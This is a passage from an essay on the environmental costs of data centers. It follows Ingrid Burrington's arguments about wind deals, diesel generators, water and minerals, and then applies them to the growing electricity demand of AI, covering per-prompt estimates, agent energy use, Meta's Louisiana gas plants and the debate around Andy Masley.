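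How much the deal helped the climate depends on what MidAmerican would have built without it. WGBH reported that Facebook had worked with the utility to expand its renewable investments, and Van Son wrote that the chance to help develop a wind project was one of the deciding factors in choosing Altoona. This suggests that at least some of the turbines would not have been built otherwise. But the utility was building one of the world's largest land-based wind farms, and Facebook accounted for only a small part of it. In Ireland, too, data centers that companies describe as green remain tied to non-renewable energy systems, according to Bresnihan (2020).

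### Whether energy use matters if the energy is clean

Cook and Tate Cantrell both told Burrington that the energy a computation uses doesn't matter much if it is renewable. This view suited them both, since Cook's organization, Greenpeace, was campaigning for renewable power and Cantrell's company was selling data-center space that ran on it. The claim is most convincing for Cantrell's site in Iceland, where the grid runs on geothermal and hydroelectric plants and so depends little on wind or sun. At Altoona, it holds only for annual totals.

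Even clean power is limited. Microsoft went to Quincy for Columbia River hydroelectricity, which the utility offered at 2.5 to 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour when the national industrial average was 6 to 7 cents. By 2011 Microsoft and Yahoo were drawing 41.8 MW there, compared with 9.5 MW for all the town's homes and small businesses. Irrigation farmers worried about higher prices or a shortage, although the utility expected the dams to meet demand.

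The utility that supplied the electricity Microsoft wasted that December could sell its surplus elsewhere, so the waste could have affected emissions. By Cook and Cantrell's reasoning, it hardly mattered because the utility had its own dams. Microsoft used an extra 5.5 MW for three days, or about 400 megawatt-hours. If that electricity had replaced coal power at 0.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it would have avoided about 360 tonnes of emissions.

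Their view is easier to defend when new demand brings at least as much new clean supply with it. Cook seems to have meant something like this when he told Burrington that the internet could help power the transition to renewables if companies built it the right way, and could make matters worse if they didn't.

### Diesel, water and quartz

Burrington makes a better objection, which is that underwriting a wind farm addresses only one of the kinds of environmental impact she lists.

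Generators are the clearest case, because data centers keep them no matter how clean the grid is. The Washington Department of Ecology (2010) explained that Quincy's power is among the most reliable in the country, but that customers want access to their data even during the occasional outage. The "2012 incident" in which Burrington says Microsoft ran its generators at full tilt happened in 2010. The New York Times reported it in 2012, along with the dispute over the fine, in which Microsoft was burning grid power.

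State records show that Microsoft's generators ran for a combined 3,615 hours in 2010, compared with 65 at Yahoo's nearby site. Microsoft told Data Center Knowledge that it had run the whole site on diesel for several days that August while connecting a new section, and that its permit allowed 4,256 hours. The 2010 total averages about 150 hours, or six days, for each of the 24 generators the company first sought permits for. "Full tilt" is therefore a fair description of part of August, but not of the whole year.

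It is also unclear whether the exhaust harmed anyone in Quincy. The state concluded that Microsoft's expansion was unlikely to affect public health. The school district's own monitors showed no dangerous levels but couldn't separate diesel exhaust from other particles. In Santa Clara, California, regulators told Microsoft that the potential cancer risk for workers at more than a dozen nearby businesses was above their threshold, but the company disputed this. The number of generators in Quincy has since grown. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Approval Order No. 18AQ-E024* (2018) approved 72 more for a single Microsoft site.

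Water use is also a local problem, and a certificate for wind power in another county does not help a city's water supply. According to *Getting Into Fights With Data Centres* (Pasek, 2023), Google's data center in The Dalles, Oregon, uses more than 350 million gallons a year, almost a third of the city's total water use.

Burrington's later research is about the minerals used in electronics. In *From War Crystals to Ordinary Sand* (2024), she challenges the old marketing line that silicon comes from ordinary sand. Chipmaking needs silicon dioxide far purer than anything on a typical beach, and she argues that the first manufacturers most likely got theirs from Brazilian quartz. The article grew out of her master's thesis, *War crystals, everlasting metal, and space-time annihilation* (2023), which also traces tantalum, a metal used in capacitors, to the Belgian Congo.

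The conclusion about quartz is an inference because, as Burrington told Whitney, nobody kept receipts for materials in the 1960s. She worked from government archives, trade catalogs and old newspapers. During the Second World War the United States paid for mines in Brazil because it needed quartz for radios, and the electronics industry later drew on the same deposits. In UDaily's *UD doctoral student examines the historical role of natural materials*, she describes largely indigenous men picking out the crystals with hand tools. Around 1974 the main American supply shifted to Spruce Pine, North Carolina. The supply still depends on a few places. *Of Silicon, Quartz, and Hurricanes* recounts how Hurricane Helene shut quartz mines in the region in 2024.

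Given this history, governments are also responsible, because American wartime spending opened the mines. Viewers and data-center operators had no part in that decision.

### Amazon in Texas and the question of demand

In early 2017 Burrington drove hours out of her way to see Amazon's Texas wind farm and found an almost empty horizon, because construction had barely begun. She describes the trip in *A Benediction for the Amazon Wind Farm Texas* (2019), an essay for an issue of Architectural Design edited by Liam Young. The essay is about power purchase agreements, in which a company backs a new wind or solar farm in return for a low, fixed price for a set number of years.

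Burrington objects that companies describe the wind farms in these contracts as both cancelling out the company's own footprint and giving the community clean power. Amazon advertised the Texas wind farm as able to power up to 90,000 homes, or about 11 megawatt-hours for each home. But if Amazon counts that electricity against its servers, nobody can also count it for the homes. She adds that Amazon had no data centers in Texas at the time.

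The distance is a weaker objection than the double counting. Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so a turbine that displaces gas in Texas is as useful as one that does so beside a data center. The county has also benefited. Amazon reports that the county's tax revenue rose 200 percent, and Burrington agrees that wind has brought reliable jobs and income to an area whose economy otherwise rises and falls with oil.

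Her main charge is that such projects "seem more designed to abdicate liability." They let a company celebrate its wind farm without saying what the computing is for or whether it justifies its environmental impact. She compares this to a country that built itself around highways and so gave up on any future without petroleum. The comparison is suggestive, but she doesn't say which computing is unnecessary or who would decide. A company could also sign a wind contract and still cut back on computing. Unlike in 2015, she now holds companies responsible for energy demand as well as supply.

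In *Terraforms* (2019), written for the magazine Ding, Burrington wonders whether enjoying a warm day in February makes her complicit in climate change, and leaves the question open. Terraforming is a science-fiction term for remaking a planet to suit humans. Burrington applies it to the spread of computers across the earth, which she considers no less to blame than the mining that supplies them. She doubts that she has enough power or agency to propose an alternative, but hopes that talking about the weather might produce "a kind of solidarity and collective power", a much broader aim than teaching engineers.

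### Lower resolution or fewer data centers

Laura Marks asks more of viewers. In her collection with colleagues, she advises them to stream less, borrow films from the library, watch ordinary television and save high-resolution video, like steak, for special occasions. She also invites filmmakers to a festival that only accepts films of five megabytes or less.

Her estimate of the energy per gigabyte was far too high, but her argument doesn't depend on it. The highest-quality video, 4K, uses 15 to 18 megabits per second, more than double the rate for high definition and nine times the rate for standard definition. Marks cites industry research showing that people use more data when their connections get faster. She calls this the Jevons paradox, in which efficiency encourages extra use that reduces or cancels the savings. If millions of viewers chose a lower resolution for years, operators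 could put off buying more equipment.

A streaming service could achieve the same thing by changing its default setting, which supports Burrington's view that companies have more power to act. But Marks also tells people to keep their phones for as long as possible. That reduces mining and manufacturing, which wind farms don't do, so viewers have more influence here than Burrington's essay suggests. Marks also wants people to lobby for carbon taxes on internet providers. Joseph Clark, writing in the same collection, is closer to Burrington. He thinks individual choices won't be enough, but that people need to see the environmental impact before governments and industry will act.

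Anne Pasek, who studies the environmental effects of digital networks at Trent University in Ontario, thinks the personal footprint is usually the wrong place to start. She argues that giving up Netflix doesn't bring a matching cut in electricity, because the network stays on regardless. She says the same of data centers, but this is less accurate because servers draw more power when they are busy. A boycott might work if enough people joined, but Greenpeace only hinted at one. When someone asks Pasek about the footprint of an online activity, she now tries to talk about how to stop the next data center from being built.

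Neighbors can organize against a data center over water, noise, electricity prices and tax breaks. Opposing the building also avoids arguments about which videos deserve to exist. Pasek objects to the Shift Project's suggestion that online pornography needs particular scrutiny. She also argues that supply creates demand in this industry, because executives build cheap storage first and businesses then find uses for it. If she is right, blocking a data center could reduce future computing, which one viewer watching less video can't do.

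Burrington and Pasek agree that the infrastructure matters more than the individual viewer, and both doubt that efficiency and green power are enough if growth continues. They differ over who should press for change. Burrington's 2015 examples mostly involve large companies pressing utilities. Pasek calls their renewable purchases "potentially quite helpful" but regards them as internal corporate business, and looks to residents instead. Her plan's weakness is that a company refused in one town can build in another, perhaps on a dirtier grid.

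She also argues that a campaign can win concessions even when it fails, and Quincy is a modest example. Patty Martin, a former mayor, and Danna Dal Porto, a retired teacher, appealed the permits for Microsoft's new generators. The state board upheld the permits in 2012, but the new permit required Microsoft to meet with administrators of the nearby elementary school, give them a direct phone contact and tell them when it would test the generators.

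Pasek makes an exception for technology workers and academics, who she says may have better uses for their effort within their own fields. The technology workers include the engineers Burrington wanted to teach.

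## How far the argument applies to the electricity demand of AI

By September 2026, when she spoke with Whitney, Burrington no longer had to explain what a data center was. She recalled that in the mid-2010s much of the public saw the internet as frivolous and separate from real life, and said that this separation has since disappeared. *Networks of New York* is out of print, and she is preparing a self-published new edition that will cover projects she left out of the first, such as NYC Mesh, a community wireless network that began with a few people putting up antennas in the East Village.

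Burrington's 2015 essay doesn't discuss AI's use of electricity, and a search found no comments by her on the subject elsewhere. Applying the essay's argument to AI is therefore an inference, not a position she has taken.

### How much electricity data centers use now

AI uses electricity in two stages: training, which produces a model, and inference, which is running the finished model for each prompt. Most of both happens in data centers, which also run email, video and ordinary business software.

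According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024 and 1.5 percent of world electricity demand. Use at AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent. The agency expects the total to reach about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3 percent of world demand, and use at AI-focused data centers to triple.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) cites the research firm Gartner, which expects servers designed for AI to use 31 percent of data centers' electricity in 2026. Gartner's total for the year is 565 TWh, so AI servers would use about 175 TWh. For the United States, *TokWatt* cites a 2024 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which estimated that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of national electricity consumption. The report projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh by 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent.

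This growth is new. The IEA's total for 2025 is more than twice what Masanet's team found for 2018, the last of the nearly flat years, and the gap is too wide for differences in method to explain. Burrington's worry about growing demand was premature in 2015, but it fits the years since 2018 well.

### From one prompt to a company's total

Google has published one of the few measurements of a commercial chatbot's energy use. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the processors and memory around them used 0.06, and idle machines held in reserve and the building's overhead used about 0.02 each.

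Suppose people send a billion such prompts a day, which is the volume OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in December 2024:

1 billion × 0.24 Wh × 365 days ≈ 88 million kWh ≈ 0.09 TWh a year

Google's data centers used 42 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). A billion prompts a day would account for 0.2 percent of that. Everyone on earth would have to send nearly 60 prompts a day to use all 42 TWh. Google's total rose by 38.4 percent in 2025, or almost 12 TWh, and a billion daily prompts would account for less than 1 percent of the increase. Even if simple AI queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, according to the IEA.

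Much of the remaining electricity isn't used for AI, since Google's data centers also run search, YouTube and other companies' software. But the figure of 0.24 watt-hours also leaves out a good deal of the electricity that AI uses, because Elsworth and colleagues measured only text and excluded training, outside networks and the user's device. Bahi's reference value for a short AI-generated video is 124 watt-hours, although published estimates range from 4 to 944.

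The largest omission is probably agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reports his own use in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, a coding agent, which called the underlying model more than 14,000 times. He estimates that this took 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt, some 600 times Google's median.

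Hausfather's logs gave him an exact count of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, but he had to estimate the energy per token. About 96 percent of the tokens came from the agent rereading its earlier work, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how much energy that takes, so his estimate ranges widely, from 60 to 290 watt-hours per prompt. He also describes himself as a heavier user than most.

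A few energy-intensive tasks can raise total electricity use without changing the median. If someone sends 99 text prompts that use 0.24 watt-hours each and gives an agent one task that uses 150, the median is still 0.24, but the average is 1.74, about seven times as high. Elsworth and colleagues found that a small share of Gemini prompts used a disproportionate amount of energy. They chose the median because it better represents a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give the total.

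Bahi calculates what different habits would add up to if a billion people shared them, using Hausfather's figure for agent tasks:

| Each person's daily use | Energy per person per day | Total for a billion people per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 short chat answers | 1.7 Wh | 0.62 TWh |
| 20 short answers and 3 that need longer reasoning | 21 Wh | 7.7 TWh |
| 20 short answers and 10 agent tasks | 1,510 Wh | 550 TWh |

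The figure in the last row is close to Gartner's total for all data centers worldwide in 2026. It is based on one man's logs and is meant to illustrate scale, not to serve as a forecast.

Demand can also grow while each task becomes more efficient. Google cut the energy used by its median Gemini prompt 33-fold in a year. Total energy use also depends on how many tasks people run, and people move on to tasks that use more energy. Someone who sends 20 chat prompts a day at 0.34 watt-hours each uses 6.8 watt-hours a day. If the energy for every kind of task then halves but that person adds one agent task a day, the daily total rises to 78 watt-hours.

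Agents also fail at some tasks, which per-task energy figures can obscure. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) describes tests in which one model finished every task but got only 76 percent right, so each correct result took nearly a third more energy than each finished task.

### Efficiency figures next to rising totals

Burrington complained in 2015 that companies talked about efficient buildings and avoided discussing their total energy use. Brandt (2026), writing for Google in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, says its data centers use 83 percent less overhead energy than the industry average. That figure compares only the overhead, which is the part of PUE above 1.0. Google's PUE is 1.09 and the average is 1.54, so for the same amount of computing, Google would use 29 percent less electricity in total than an average operator. Google's electricity demand rose 37 percent in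 2025, and another year of such growth would nearly cancel that advantage.

However, Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, discloses the 37 percent growth in the same post. Burrington's complaint now applies better to the figure per prompt, which is accurate for a typical text exchange but easy to mistake for a measure of AI's total demand.

Brandt reports that Google's operational emissions fell by 2 percent in 2025, while Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's emissions reached a record. Both can be true because operational emissions leave out suppliers, whose emissions rose by 25 percent. Google also subtracts the clean power it buys under contract. Over 2025 as a whole, it bought enough renewable energy to match all of its electricity use, but carbon-free sources supplied only 65 percent of the electricity its data centers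 used, down from 66 percent in 2024.

The choice of accounting also affects the emissions estimate for a single prompt. Elsworth and colleagues estimate 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, using a rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour after subtracting Google's clean-power purchases. The grids that supply Google's data centers averaged 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, three times as much but still very little.

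### What users and large companies can change

The case for Burrington's view that users have little leverage is even stronger for people who only chat with an AI system than it was for streaming. Heavy users of agents have somewhat more leverage. At Hausfather's rate, a year of coding with agents takes about 1,100 kilowatt-hours, nearly twice what Koomey found for an average new American refrigerator, so the refrigerator comparison that was wrong for phones would understate his use. Hausfather says that sending simple tasks to a smaller model can cut the energy per token by a factor of five to seven, and he increasingly does this. But the emissions from a year of his agent use are roughly 2 percent of an average American's total, and he doubts that restraint by people like him will change the trend.

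Doug Belshaw, a critic of AI's environmental impact, says that companies are putting AI into so many products that people are almost forced to use it. If so, the companies control much of the demand as well as the supply.

Burrington's remark that Google and Facebook were a minor part of the industry is out of date. Around 2010 Google used less than 1 percent of the electricity used by data centers worldwide. In 2025 it used 42 TWh, almost 9 percent of the IEA's worldwide total, and accounted for about a sixth of the growth in that total that year. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75 percent in 2026. Decisions at a few firms therefore matter far more than they did when she wrote.

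Those firms still put money into clean power. Technology companies signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. A case in Nevada shows pressure on a utility more clearly than the examples in Burrington's essay. In 2024 Google proposed that NV Energy buy 115 MW of geothermal power and resell it to Google, and state regulators approved the arrangement a year later.

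### Ten gas plants in Louisiana

Meta, which Burrington knew as Facebook, has used its influence over another utility to get gas-fired power. It is building Hyperion, an AI data center complex in Richland Parish, northeastern Louisiana. Blum (2026), in *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*, reports that Meta will pay for ten plants, which the utility Entergy will build.

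State regulators approved the first three, with a combined capacity of 2,262 MW, in August 2025. Environmental, consumer and industrial groups had objected, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Meta and Entergy announced the other seven in March 2026, and S&P Global puts their capacity at 5,200 MW. The ten have a combined capacity of about 7,500 MW, more than 50 times that of the Iowa wind project that brought Facebook to Altoona. At an average of 65 percent of capacity, they would generate about 42 TWh a year, as much as all of Google's data centers used in 2025.

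The March agreement also provides for up to 2,500 MW of solar power and about 240 miles of transmission lines, all at Meta's expense, according to Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026). The solar panels would make up at most a quarter of the new capacity and a smaller share of the electricity, because they produce nothing at night.

Burrington was right that a big enough customer can change what a utility builds. Energy Connects' *Meta's Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* (2026) reports that Entergy raised its four-year spending plan by nearly a third, to $57 billion, mainly to build power plants for Meta. But the financial self-interest behind the earlier wind deals can also lead companies to gas, because they now most need a large, steady supply as soon as possible. Some developers aren't waiting for a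 utility. The IEA expects gas plants on data centers' own sites to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States, because connecting to the grid takes so long.

Entergy says Meta is covering all the extra costs of serving Hyperion. S&P Global notes that most states, including those Entergy supplies in the Southeast, had no effective safeguards to keep such costs off other customers' bills. By late June 2026, 20 states had approved at least one special tariff for very large users.

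### The public is paying attention

Little of this concerned the public in 2015. Americans are now broadly "quite negative about data centers", a researcher told the Harvard Gazette (2026), and residents have stopped many projects. Data centers helped swing elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia in November 2025, according to Energy Connects' *AI and Affordability Dominate First Day of BloombergNEF Energy Summit* (2026). Some cities and counties have paused permits and construction while they write rules on location, electricity, water and noise. One is Merrillville, Indiana, whose council president explained its one-year pause to a researcher writing in Fortune (2026).

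Burrington thought people ignored computing's impact because it happened somewhere else, and the change fits that explanation. Caltech's *Data Centers and Community Priorities* (2026) similarly argues that new construction has dispelled the illusion that the cloud has no physical presence. But people learned about data centers more from developers wanting to build near them than from the teaching Burrington recommended. Their main concerns are electricity bills, water, tax breaks and the small number of jobs, so a town can oppose a data center without anyone there thinking about their own use of AI.

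Attention to AI's resource use hasn't always helped people understand it, either. One popular claim is that a single chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water. *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) reports that the researcher behind the claim now thinks current models use roughly 30 times less.

### Andy Masley's case and the replies to it

Andy Masley, an independent researcher, has become the most prominent critic of such claims. In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, he estimates that a chatbot prompt, with its share of training and hardware included, produces less than 1/150,000 of the average American's daily emissions. At that rate, adding 1 percent to someone's emissions would take 1,500 prompts a day. Masley says about 1,000, and he told Bateman 200 to 1,000. Even if the number is 200, someone who uses a chatbot occasionally has little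 reason to worry about the emissions.

Masley also argues that reading 1,000 answers would take six and a half hours, during which the reader isn't driving or doing anything else that uses much energy. This doesn't apply to agents, which can keep working while their user does something else. In Hausfather's logs, the model's own output made up only 0.4 percent of the tokens. Hausfather accepts Masley's arithmetic for chat but thinks it is less and less relevant to how people use AI.

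Masley wants people to compare data centers with other industries, not with a household. A data center puts a heavy load on its local grid because it handles small tasks for a great many people in one building. By his account, data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, use about 10 percent of the county's water and 3 percent of its land, and bring in about $1.3 billion a year in county taxes. He also found that *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao, had overstated a planned data center's water use relative to a Chilean city's by a factor of about a thousand. The error came from confusing liters with cubic meters, much like the mix-up of bits and bytes in the streaming dispute, and the publisher issued a correction.

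Masley thinks Elon Musk's data center added an unacceptable amount of air pollution to poor communities, and that noise from gas turbines in Ashburn, Virginia, is a real harm. He sees both as failures of local regulation that don't justify stopping the industry.

The case for contesting the growth itself starts from AI's total electricity use. Brandt acknowledges that Google is building AI infrastructure faster than the grid is getting cleaner. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* estimates that air pollution from data centers could cause 1,300 premature deaths in the United States by 2030, and warns that companies are turning to dirtier on-site power. Hausfather, who doesn't oppose the growth, points out that total use has risen even though AI chips have become about 150 times as efficient since 2016. He thinks the source of the electricity will matter far more than the number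 of prompts people type.

Better evidence could settle some of this. AI companies could publish measurements of the energy that agents use, which would replace Hausfather's estimate. Evidence could also settle how data centers affect household bills, though that is difficult to determine. Masley cites a Berkeley Lab study in which the states that added the most data centers had some of the smallest increases in residential electricity prices. But statewide averages can hide differences between utilities, and the IEA says the effect depends on whether a region has spare power and how regulators divide the costs.

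Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. The IEA expects data centers' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be about 2 percent of the electricity sector's emissions. Masley can call that modest for something a billion people use. An opponent can answer that emissions need to fall and that 2 percent is too much for a product they consider useless or harmful.

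Masley accepts that this is a dispute about values, but he objects when people present it as a fact about the climate. He compares them to Catholic environmentalists who discover that Protestant churches waste energy and want those churches shut down. His own argument also includes the value judgment that a widely used product is entitled to a larger share of emissions. Belshaw's complaint weakens his argument, because the number of users doesn't show how many of them wanted AI. Burrington raised the same issue in her 2019 essay on Amazon's wind farm.

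The local disputes also have both elements. Masley thinks most residents would accept a data center if they saw how much tax it pays. The researcher who spoke to the Harvard Gazette thinks data centers are a bad deal for the places that host them, partly because of the tax breaks. A county can calculate how much revenue is left after those breaks, but its residents may still disagree about whether the money makes up for a constant hum.
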